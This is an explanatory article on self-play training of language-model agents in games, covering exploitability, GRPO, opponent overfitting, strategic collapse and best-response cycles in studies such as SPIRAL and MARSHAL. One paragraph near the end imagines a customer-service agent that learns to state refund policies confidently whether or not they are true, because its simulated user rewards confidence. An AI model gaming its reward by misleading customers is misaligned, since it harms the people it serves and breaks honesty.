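# Strategic collapse and degenerate equilibria in self-play training of language-model agents

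## What is self-play training of a language model, and what does collapse mean?

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. It also notes that self-play needs a great deal of computation and can settle on strategies that are not the best available.

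Self-play is attractive for language models mostly because it reduces the need for human-made data. Training a model to reason usually takes problems with known answers, which people have to write and check. In a game, the rules determine the result, and an opponent that shares the learner's weights gets stronger whenever the learner does. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for board games, poker and bargaining games played in text.

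A model trained only against itself may get better at playing itself and at nothing else. Strategic collapse happens when training narrows a model's behaviour to something that scores well with its training partners and badly with others. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a clear case from self-play on a negotiation game. The training reward and the length of the games both grew normally, which the paper attributes to the model learning the game's mechanics. Over the same period, the model's win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0, fell. One outside opponent is limited evidence, but anyone watching only the training curves would have thought the run was healthy.

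### One training step

In SPIRAL, a system by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both sides of a game of tic-tac-toe. A program writes out the board as text, adds a prompt that names the role to play, and passes both to the model. The model writes some reasoning and then a move. The program extracts the move, updates the board and gives the new position to the same model with the other role's prompt. Scores come only at the end of the game, when the winning side gets +1 and the losing side −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

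The model here is a policy: a rule, fixed by its weights and its prompt, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the weights so that responses which went with a high reward become more probable. SPIRAL does this with REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods of its kind, which moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t \in T_0} R_0 \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, 0) \;+\; \sum_{t \in T_1} R_1 \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, 1)$$

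averaged over many games. $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the turns of the two players, $s_t$ is the position, $y_t$ the whole response written at that turn, and $R_0 = -R_1$ the result. If X wins, every response written as X becomes more likely in its position and every response written as O becomes less likely. This is crude, since a good defensive move in a lost game gets pushed down with the rest, and it works only because the accidents average out over a large number of games. To reduce the noise, practitioners subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect, and call the remainder the advantage. Its sign decides whether training makes a response more or less likely.

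A model playing a win-or-lose game against its current self scores zero on average, however well or badly it plays, because the two players' rewards cancel. Its average self-play score therefore can't show whether it has learned anything. In the SPIRAL run for which Liu and colleagues give statistics, the first and second players' win rates in self-play add up to 100 per cent at every checkpoint, while the model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rises from 12.5 per cent before training to 67.4 per cent at step 400.

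The term self-play also covers a family of methods that involve no game. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, SPIN, as training a model to favour expert answers from a fixed dataset over answers written by its own previous version. Related methods such as SPPO and INPO replace the expert with a preference judge.

### Games, best responses and exploitability

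The ways self-play can fail depend on how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, while in a cooperative game the players share an objective. Most realistic situations are mixed-motive. For these, *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines player $i$'s payoff as a weighted average, $u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha_i)v^{\text{col}}$, where $v_i^{\text{self}}$ is the player's private payoff, $v^{\text{col}}$ is the group's payoff, and $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, measures the player's self-interest.

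A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least the best worst-case result the game allows, whatever policy the opponent uses.

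Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that. In the convention of *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library for games, one computes for each player how much it would gain by switching to a best response, and takes the average of the two gains:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy. When both players use the same policy in a symmetric zero-sum game, the two gains are equal, and exploitability is the average amount per game that an opponent would win by playing the best response to that policy. Rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, illustrates the calculation.

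| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent's payoff with rock | with paper | with scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the mix that favours rock, paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so its average gain is 0.25. All three policies average 0 against themselves, so the self-play score again does not distinguish the worst from the best. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds the two gains instead of averaging them, which would turn the 1 and the 0.25 into 2 and 0.5, so comparing results across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

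Finding the best response is much harder in a game played with language than it is here. In principle it is still an ordinary learning problem, because once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces a single-agent task. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training an opponent by reinforcement learning to approximate the best response. An imperfectly trained opponent wins less than a perfect one would, so a low exploitability estimate may only mean that the opponent was poorly trained.

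When players' interests overlap, an equilibrium no longer guarantees good play. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the prisoner's dilemma: two prisoners who both confess serve seven years each, two who both deny serve two years each, and a lone confessor serves one year while the other serves eight. Confessing is the best response to either choice, so mutual confession is the only equilibrium, even though each prisoner would serve five fewer years if both denied. Purely cooperative games pose a different problem because they often have several equilibria. If two players each choose A or B and earn a point only when they match, "always A" and "always B" are both perfect solutions, but a player trained on one earns nothing with a partner trained on the other.

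### The GRPO formula

Much current work on language models computes the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. The model writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, each earns a reward $r_i$, and the group itself serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

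Suppose a model gives four answers to one problem, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four answers earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage measures only how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt.

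This scheme works less well in games with several turns and players, because positions diverge after the first few moves, expected reward differs between player roles, and a single number has to cover everything a player did. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), for example, trains a model on multi-turn dialogues in this way, and a useful question gets the same advantage as a redundant one in the same conversation. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when rewards arrive during play, GRPO still subtracts an estimate for the opening position from the total return, so rewards a player has already collected affect how it scores later moves, which could not have influenced those rewards. The method is exact for a single response with one final reward, but its bias grows as the value of the position changes during play.

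### Two set-ups: SPIRAL and MARSHAL

Much of the evidence on language models that play games against themselves comes from two systems, SPIRAL and MARSHAL. SPIRAL appeared in June 2025 and was revised in March 2026. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025 and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its main point of comparison is SPIRAL, and it adds a cooperative game.

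| | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base, Octothinker-8B-Base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-8B as a check on scale |
| Training games | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker, Simple Negotiation | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker, Mini Hanabi |
| Game reward | −1, 0 or +1 at the end | Win, draw or loss in tic-tac-toe; chips won or lost in poker; shared points in Hanabi |
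| Update | REINFORCE, with a separate baseline for each game and role | GRPO, changed to judge each turn and each role separately |
| Training steps | 400 | 200 |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | None | Yes, with weight 0.2 |

In both systems, the same weights play every seat, and only the prompt tells the model which seat it occupies. For instance, MARSHAL's tic-tac-toe prompt tells the model that it plays X against another player, who plays O, but not that the other player is the same model.

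Kuhn Poker is about the smallest game in which bluffing makes sense. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may pass or bet one more chip. Passing after the other player's bet gives up the pot, and otherwise the higher card wins. The game is small enough that its Nash equilibrium can be computed exactly, and Yuan and colleagues use that equilibrium as a test opponent. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade five resources, which they value differently. A trade can therefore increase the value of both players' holdings, but SPIRAL's reward depends only on whether a player wins, draws or loses, which makes the game zero-sum during training.

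Unlike in the other games, the two players in Mini Hanabi win or lose together. Each sees the other's three cards but not its own, and they have to play the cards of each of two colours in ascending order. A player may spend one of a few shared tokens to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Each correctly played card earns both players a point, up to four, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero.

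MARSHAL's reward also depends on things other than winning. A correctly formatted action earns 0.05, while an invalid one receives −10 and ends the game. The paper also describes a length penalty, but the formula as written gives a bonus of up to 0.5 for a very short response and nothing from 2,048 tokens on. This bonus is small next to four points in Hanabi, but it consistently rewards brevity, so it is one possible reason for a model's reasoning getting shorter.

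Neither system collapses in its main configuration. SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base over eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, but that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 23.9 to 25.9. Yuan and colleagues report improvements of up to 28.7 per cent on games that their model had not trained on. In both papers, the collapses occurred in comparison runs, where the researchers removed a component or replaced the self-play partner with a fixed opponent. These runs are useful as experiments, but we cannot use them to estimate how often a well-built run fails.

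### Four kinds of failure

Researchers use "collapse" loosely. Liu and colleagues describe "thinking collapse", Yuan and colleagues describe "strategic mode collapse", and *Breaking the Impasse* describes an "evolution impasse", all of which are different problems. Most reported cases fall into one of four types, though a single run can show more than one.

A model overfits to an opponent when its success depends on that opponent's habits. Suppose the training partner at tic-tac-toe never blocks the left-hand column. The model learns to fill that column and wins every game, but it doesn't learn what to do when an opponent blocks it. The risk is clearest with a fixed opponent. Self-play reduces it because the partner changes as the learner does, but a partner with the same weights is also likely to have the same blind spots.

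Cycling requires a non-transitive game, one in which A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the first version of a model always plays rock, a second version trained to beat it always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version has a 100% win rate against the previous one, which looks like steady progress. But exploitability stays at 1 throughout, and after three rounds of training the model is back where it began. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that cycling makes progress hard to measure.

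A model can also lose its reasoning or its variety. When Liu and colleagues removed SPIRAL's role-specific baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it began answering with little more than the word "bet". In Kuhn Poker, an opponent can exploit a player who bets with every card by folding the jack and betting with the queen and king. The opponent loses one chip with the jack, breaks even on average with the queen and wins two chips with the king, for an average profit of a third of a chip per game. A model can also lose variety without giving short answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites work in which long conversations between copies of a model drifted into the same few states whatever the topic.

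The remaining failure is a degenerate equilibrium, a stable outcome of training that satisfies the reward but defeats the purpose. In cooperative games, this is typically a private convention, a signal whose meaning only agents trained together share. Two Hanabi players might come to use a hint about red cards to mean "play your leftmost card". This could work perfectly for them, and because neither could earn more reward by changing strategy alone, training would not move them away from it. A newcomer who takes the hint as information about red cards will play the wrong card and lose the team a life. MARSHAL's Hanabi scores come from self-play, so they cannot show whether its agents rely on such conventions. Cross-play could test this by pairing agents from separate training runs.

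Degenerate equilibria also occur outside cooperative settings, and even outside games in the everyday sense. In another branch of self-play, one copy of a model, the proposer, invents tasks and another, the solver, attempts them. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a version in which the proposer supplies a Python function with an input and the solver predicts the printed output. The pair collapsed irreversibly under every reward design in the study when there was no filter on which tasks entered the training data.

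## Does a model trained against one opponent learn the game or the opponent?

Overfitting to an opponent is the easiest of the four failures to produce on purpose. A researcher keeps one player's policy fixed, trains the other against it, and then tests the trained model on different opponents and games. Liu et al. and Yuan et al. both include runs like this for comparison with self-play. In both papers, most of the fixed-opponent models did poorly outside the setting they were trained in. Both groups conclude that these models had learned to exploit one player, but the results also fit other explanations.

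### How a fixed opponent changes the problem

In a two-player game, the value of a move depends on how the other player answers it. When the opponent's policy $\mu$ never changes, its answers become part of the environment, in the same way as the shuffle of a deck. If the learner makes move $a$ in position $s$, the probability that its next turn begins in position $s'$ is

$$P_\mu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} \mu(b \mid s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

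where $b$ runs over the opponent's possible replies and $T$ stands for the rules of the game. The learner now faces a single-player problem, and the best solution to it is the best response to $\mu$. Nothing in the reward refers to any other opponent.

Replies that $\mu$ never makes have zero weight in this sum, so the model gets no practice answering them. It also has no reason to be unpredictable, because a single-player problem of this kind always has an optimal policy that makes the same move every time in a given situation. For example, the best response to a rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock is to play paper every time, which loses every round to someone who plays scissors.

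Training against a perfect opponent, one that plays an equilibrium strategy, creates another problem, because exploitable strategies can earn as much reward as sound ones. Suppose that in Kuhn Poker the learner moves first and holds the jack, the lowest card. If it passes and then folds to any bet, it loses one chip whatever the opponent holds. If it bluffs by betting, an equilibrium opponent always calls with the king and calls one time in three with the queen. The learner therefore loses two chips against the king. Against the queen, it loses two chips a third of the time and wins one chip two thirds of the time, which averages to zero. The opponent is equally likely to hold either card, so bluffing also loses one chip on average. A learner that always bluffs with the jack gets the same average reward as one that never does, and training does not favor either, although other opponents could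 punish a player who always bluffs. Training against an equilibrium opponent teaches a model little beyond how to avoid outright blunders, such as calling a bet with the jack.

### Does a rising win rate show exploitation?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with three fixed opponents: a player that moves at random, Mistral Small 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The random opponent led to collapse. Their explanation is that the rewards against such a player are close to random, though positive on average, and so carry little information about good play. With the two language models as opponents, training helped at first and then levelled off. They support their diagnosis of exploitation with these win rates:

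| Training step | Gemini-trained model against Gemini | Self-play model against its own version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

SPIRAL takes the rising win rate in the middle column as a sign of exploitation, and the flat one in the right-hand column as a sign that self-play keeps the challenge constant. But the columns measure different things. A model that changes slowly will score about 50 per cent against its own recent past whether it is improving, standing still or cycling through the same strategies. A rising win rate against a fixed opponent can also come from ordinary learning. SPIRAL's self-play model improved nearly as much against Gemini 2.0 Flash without training against it, so a rise of this size doesn't require exploitation.

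Some of the early rise in win rate probably has little to do with strategy. In SPIRAL's self-play run on three games, the average game lasted 1.69 moves before training and 7.63 by step 128. At Kuhn Poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 21.5 per cent of games, while a random player won 31.3 per cent. Both figures suggest that the untrained model often failed to produce a usable move, and learning to do so would raise the win rate against any opponent. The samples may also be small. Liu and colleagues give no game counts for the table, but 37.5 and 62.5 per cent are three eighths and five eighths, which would fit 8 or 16 games. If 62.5 per cent represents ten wins in 16 games, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 85 per cent.

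The results outside the game are better evidence. After training on Kuhn Poker alone, the self-play model averaged 43.4 per cent on eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 34.0 for the untrained model, 33.4 for the model trained against Gemini and 29.6 for the one trained against Mistral. The Gemini-trained model's score on the AMC mathematics competition fell from 42.4 to 29.8, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.2 to 55.5. Self-play transferred much better overall, but it is unclear whether exploitation was the reason, since the paper doesn't identify the strategy that the model is supposed to have found in Gemini's play. A direct test would have the Gemini-trained model play Mistral and the Mistral-trained model play Gemini. A model that had learned poker should play nearly as well against the new opponent.

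### A score of zero in every other game

Yuan and colleagues used stronger fixed opponents. For tic-tac-toe they used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a program that picks a move by playing out simulated continuations, with 100 simulations per move. For Kuhn Poker they used the equilibrium policy. They then tested each trained model on both training games, on Mini Hanabi and on three larger games: Connect Four, Simple Hanabi and Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting.

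The raw scores from the paper's appendix are below. Where there are two numbers, one is for games where the model moved first and the other for games where it moved second. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four scores range from −1 (all lost) to +1 (all won). Poker scores are in chips per game, and Hanabi scores are in points.

| Test | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Tic-tac-toe, self-play | Tic-tac-toe, fixed opponent | Kuhn Poker, self-play | Kuhn Poker, fixed opponent |
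|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, MCTS with 100 simulations | 0.403 / −0.629 | 0.506 / −0.358 | 0.760 / −0.161 | 0.397 / −0.490 | −1.000 / −1.000 |
| Tic-tac-toe, MCTS with 1,000 simulations | −0.374 / −0.687 | −0.278 / −0.379 | −0.378 / −0.162 | −0.388 / −0.538 | −1.000 / −1.000 |
| Kuhn Poker, equilibrium | −0.148 / −0.141 | −0.119 / −0.142 | −0.146 / −0.090 | −0.107 / −0.103 | −0.114 / −0.117 |
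| Connect Four, MCTS with 10 simulations | −0.462 / −0.912 | −0.387 / −0.703 | −0.593 / −0.887 | −0.448 / −0.746 | −1.000 / −1.000 |
| Leduc Hold'em, near-equilibrium | −0.629 / −0.691 | −0.518 / −0.702 | −0.632 / −0.616 | −0.460 / −0.327 | −1.124 / −1.003 |
| Mini Hanabi | 1.200 | 2.019 | 1.397 | 1.799 | 0.000 |
| Simple Hanabi | 0.833 | 1.785 | 0.733 | 1.761 | 0.000 |

The model trained on tic-tac-toe against MCTS became the best tic-tac-toe player of the group. Against the stronger search program, it did worse than the self-play model when moving first and better when moving second, with a slightly higher average over the two seats. This gives little support to the idea that it learned only the habits of one opponent. However, its training transferred poorly to other games. The self-play model improved on untrained Qwen3-4B in Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi, while the fixed-opponent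 model stayed close to where it began. The fixed-opponent model did better on single-agent mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, where its seven scores average 65.9, compared with 63.5 for the self-play model and 60.7 for the untrained one. Part of this lead comes from AIME, a set of 30 competition problems in which a difference of three problems changes the score by ten percentage points.

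In the main text, the poker model trained against the equilibrium scores 0.00 on every game except Kuhn Poker, on a scale where zero is the worst result any of the models produced. Yuan and colleagues call this "strategic mode collapse".

Invalid answers would explain these numbers more simply than bad strategy would. According to the prompts, an answer in the wrong format loses the game at once, or all the lives in Hanabi. Over 1,000 games, the model averaged exactly −1.000 in both seats, even against a Connect Four program that looks at only ten continuations per move. A weak player who makes legal moves should win or draw occasionally, as the untrained model did. The poker model also kept its general ability, averaging 59.9 on the seven benchmarks, less than a point below the untrained model.

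The reward may explain this outcome. Against an equilibrium opponent, many choices earn the same number of chips, so the game provides little guidance, while the format reward and the bonus for brevity still apply on every turn. The model might therefore learn to answer "pass" or "bet" briefly and in the right format whatever the prompt contains. Both answers are illegal in all the other games, including Leduc Hold'em, where the legal answers are fold, call and raise. This is a conjecture, and the Leduc scores don't fit it perfectly, because a loss of 1.124 chips per game is more than the one-chip ante, so the model probably made a few legal bets. A score of zero in Hanabi doesn't prove that the model made illegal moves either, since a player can get that score without breaking any rule by never playing a card.

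A count of invalid moves would show whether they explain the zeros, but Yuan and colleagues don't give one. They do count overlong answers in a different experiment, on the length bonus. With the bonus, the tic-tac-toe specialist lost 9.6 per cent of its Mini Hanabi games by writing too much. Without it, the share was 20.4 per cent, and the rescaled Hanabi score fell from 50.5 to 38.2. So the form of a model's answers can considerably affect its game scores in this system. If invalid answers explain the zeros, training against the fixed opponent still narrowed the model badly, but we could learn little about its strategy from the experiment.

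Scores in Kuhn Poker itself are too noisy to distinguish the two poker models. Every game ends with a gain or loss of one or two chips, so an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of at least 0.03 chips. The self-play and fixed-opponent models differ by less than that, 0.007 chips in one seat and 0.014 in the other.

### Fixed opponents and mismatched opponents

In these experiments, the fixed opponent was also much stronger or much weaker than the learner, at least at the start, and that alone can harm training. If a model wins with probability $p$ and the reward is +1 or −1, the variance of the reward is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when the players are evenly matched and 0 when one of them always wins. Early in SPIRAL's run against Gemini, the model won no games, so nearly every game had the same reward and the advantages were close to zero.

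*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) varied the opponent's strength. Its method, SCO-PAL, has three stages. The model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, first plays many games against an assigned opponent. A program then scores each move in each position by the model's win rate in the games containing it, $r(s,a) = N_{\text{win}}/N_{\text{all}}$. Finally, the model trains on the stored moves, first by imitating those that score above 0.5, and then by learning from good and bad moves together through KTO, which needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each response.

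The games were Breakthrough, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker, Liar's Dice and Nim, and the training opponents were a random player, a copy of the model, and MCTS at six strengths from 5 to 1,000 simulations. Before training, the model won about 57 per cent of its games against the random player, about half against itself, 35 per cent against the weakest MCTS and 5 per cent against the strongest. Zhang and colleagues found that self-play produced the largest variety of moves and the best balance between good and bad ones. It also led to the best results after training, raising the average win rate against four test opponents (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a random player and MCTS with 1,000 simulations) from 32.2 to 50.1 per cent.

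In this comparison, the self-play opponent is as fixed as the others, because the model plays a frozen copy of itself and its weights change only after the games end. The advantage of self-play here must therefore come from something about the data, most likely the even match, rather than from an opponent that adapts, the explanation Liu and colleagues prefer for SPIRAL. Evenness may not be the whole explanation, because the variance of the reward is still 0.91 at a win rate of 35 per cent, yet the weakest search program was a worse training opponent than the copy.

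Zhang and colleagues also enlarged the data from games against that program, by resampling moves already in it, until it was as large as the self-play data. Performance fell, and it fell by about 3 per cent more when they also matched the numbers of good and bad moves. They conclude that more data can't replace varied data, but the test shows only that repeating the same moves doesn't help. New games against the same opponent might have done better.

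Strong players were more useful to the model as examples than as opponents. Its win rate improved when it imitated winning moves from games between two search programs, and it improved most when those programs ran only five simulations. Adding SCO-PAL self-play to this imitation training raised the win rate against the 1,000-simulation program by another 2.4 points.

The self-play model improved more against some opponents than others. In Kuhn Poker, its win rate rose from 20.9 to 45 per cent against GPT-4 but fell from 39 to 35 per cent against a random player. It did not win or draw a game of Connect Four or Nim against the strongest search program. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of eight points against a random player on three games that were not used in training. Nearly all of the gain came from the prisoner's dilemma, where the win rate rose from 37 to 60 per cent. The win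 rate rose by four points in the dice game Pig and fell by four in a blind auction.

### Beating a simple rule and losing to a better player

A game with a known solution makes it easier to tell skill from exploitation. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play a repeated form of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoff is the reverse. At equilibrium both players choose at random. A player who does so averages zero against anyone, so any large gain must come from predicting the opponent.

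One of their models went through 600 updates with GRPO. This was an offline run, in which a model learns from stored data, and so it was not self-play. Over 20 matches for each entry, the model's average score per match was:

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeats a choice that won, changes one that lost | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| ToM2: a program that models how the other player learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
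| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

A score of +38.3 out of 50 means that the model chose correctly in 88 per cent of rounds, so a test against only the simple rule would suggest that it had mastered the game. Against GPT-5.4, it would have done better by choosing at random. Its score of −17.5 as hider means that GPT-5.4 found it in about two rounds out of three, so its choices must have followed a pattern. Xie and colleagues have no scores for the same model before this training, so we can't tell how much of the pattern the training created.

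Scores from before and after training are available for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers fine-tuned on recorded matches labelled with the right action. Against ToM2, one of the opponents in the training data, its seeker score rose from −13.5 to +2.3 and its hider score from −14.4 to −1.2. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider. Its success therefore depended on its role as well as its opponent.

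In a further experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the opponent's moves instead of making its own. The model estimated the probability of the opponent's next action from the history of the match and a description of the opponent's type and settings. With the description, its mean squared error on new matches fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for always predicting 50 per cent. On another set of matches, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052, so most of the skill had depended on being told who the opponent was. When the researchers continued training and left out the description in half of the examples, the error without it was about a third lower than that of a model that always had it, although predictions for the simplest of the learning opponents got worse. This suggests that varying the opponents and making the model work out from play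 which one it faces could reduce dependence on a particular opponent.

Dialogue training can have the same structure without being a game. Suppose a customer-service agent practises with one simulated user, played by a language model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt. The user's replies are then part of the environment, as $\mu$ was above. If this user accepts any refund policy the agent states confidently, the agent will earn reward for confident statements whether or not they are true. Sampling the user's replies with more randomness would vary their wording, but the user might still accept whatever the agent states confidently. Testing the agent with a different simulator, or with people, could expose the problem.

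### What a co-trained opponent leaves unsolved

Self-play keeps the match close to even and removes the fixed target, but at any update the model is still learning to beat one opponent, its current self. It practices only the positions that two copies of that policy reach. SPIRAL trains for 400 steps of 128 samples, or 51,200 samples in total, so a line of play that comes up once in 10,000 samples appears about five times in the whole run, while an outside opponent may choose it in every game.

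A perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe, so losses are a clear measure of what a model still has to learn. MARSHAL's self-play specialist averaged −0.278 moving first and −0.379 moving second against the stronger search program, so it lost at least 28 and 38 per cent of those games, respectively.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a SPIRAL-trained model on Kuhn Poker, a game in SPIRAL's own training set. Moving first against the equilibrium policy, it lost 0.301 chips per game, about twice the untrained model's loss of 0.148. The best possible result from that position is a loss of 0.056. Differences in prompt wording between the two systems may account for some of the gap, but the result still suggests that self-play had not taught the model sound poker.

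A good score against one outside opponent doesn't show whether a model has learned the game either. Liu and colleagues trained three specialists by self-play, one each on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and negotiation, and tested them on Pig Dice, which none of them had seen. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three won between 97 and 99 per cent of their games. When they played one another, the poker specialist won 91.7 per cent and the negotiation specialist won 1.1 per cent.

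More self-play doesn't always help either. Zhang and colleagues repeated their procedure for three rounds. The base model played itself in the first round, and in each later round the newest model played its predecessor. The average win rate against outside opponents rose for two rounds, then dipped slightly in the third. They attribute the dip to overfitting from repeated training, which may have narrowed the range of strategies the model used.

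## Why can each new version beat the last one without getting better?

Something other than overfitting may have caused the dip that Zhang and colleagues found in their third round. A model that trains against its predecessor can learn to beat it without improving against other opponents. In a non-transitive game, it can do this in every round and still end up where it began.

### The best-response cycle

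In the rock-paper-scissors cycle described earlier, each version plays the best response to the one before. The table adds the results between versions, with +1 for winning every game and −1 for losing every game:

| Version | Always plays | Against the previous version | Against the version before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | | | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | +1 | | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |
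| 4 | Rock | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | Paper | +1 | −1 | 1 |

From version 3 on, every version beats the one before it but loses every game to the one two versions back. This happens because each version responds only to the latest opponent. The average of versions 1 to 3 plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. Fictitious play breaks the cycle by responding to an average of past versions.

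Kuhn Poker has a similar cycle. Suppose a model always bluffs with the jack when it moves first, always folds the queen when it faces a bet, and plays the king sensibly. The best response keeps bluffing, because its opponent folds the queen, but it calls with the queen, because half the bets it faces are bluffs. Bluffing against this second version loses two chips, while checking loses one, so the third version stops bluffing. A bet now always means a king, so the fourth version folds the queen. Bluffing then works again, and the fifth version is the same as the first. At equilibrium, neither player has a reason to change, and the player who moves second calls with the queen one time in three.

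### Small steps also go in circles

Each update to a language model shifts its probabilities slightly rather than replacing one fixed strategy with another. In rock-paper-scissors, even these small shifts don't settle at the equilibrium.

Suppose a model plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Against this mix, rock earns 0 on average, paper +0.1 and scissors −0.1. Gradient ascent moves the probabilities in proportion to these payoffs, so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.4, 0.31, 0.29). The new version beats the old one by 0.002 points per game. But an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.11 points per game against the new version, up from 0.10 against the old one.

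The geometry explains why. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the model's probabilities and the equilibrium after $t$ updates. The gradient is always at right angles to $\delta_t$ and $\sqrt{3}$ times as long, so by Pythagoras's theorem a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\|\delta_{t+1}\|^2 = (1+3\eta^2)\,\|\delta_t\|^2$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each update turns the policy about 10 degrees around the equilibrium and moves it about 1.5 per cent further away. A full circle takes about 37 updates, after which the policy is roughly 70 per cent further from equilibrium than when it started. Smaller steps reduce the outward drift, but they never move the policy closer to equilibrium. This calculation assumes exact gradients and updates that act directly on the three probabilities. In a neural network, updates act on the weights, and the path is less regular.

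*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses the "disc game" as its standard example of cycling. Each policy is a point in a disc and beats the policies up to half a turn away from it in one direction. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a more general result about regularised learning, in which players favour strategies that have done well but are penalised for extreme choices. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever penalty each player uses.

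The calculation above holds the opponent fixed when computing the learner's gradient. If both sides moved together, there would be nothing to improve, because a policy's average payoff against itself is always zero. The same problem can arise in GRPO. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that if one output is scored in both roles within a single group, the rewards cancel and the strategic gradient is exactly zero.

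Experiments on small systems agree with the theory. In *GARIP* (2026), plain self-play cycles through almost pure strategies in rock-paper-scissors, and its exploitability stays around 2 on random matrix games. The paper also trains small neural networks on Kuhn Poker. Over ten runs, the average strategy from plain self-play has an exploitability of 0.373, compared with 0.043 for fictitious play, though the higher figure could have causes other than cycling.

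### Separating skill from cycles

Most games combine skill with cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average payoff of policy $v$ against policy $w$, and let $f(v)$ be the average of $\phi(v,\cdot)$ over all the policies under study. Then

$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w)$$

The bracket is the transitive part, in which each policy has a rating and the difference in ratings determines the result. The remainder, $c$, is the cyclic part, in which every policy's gains against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others.

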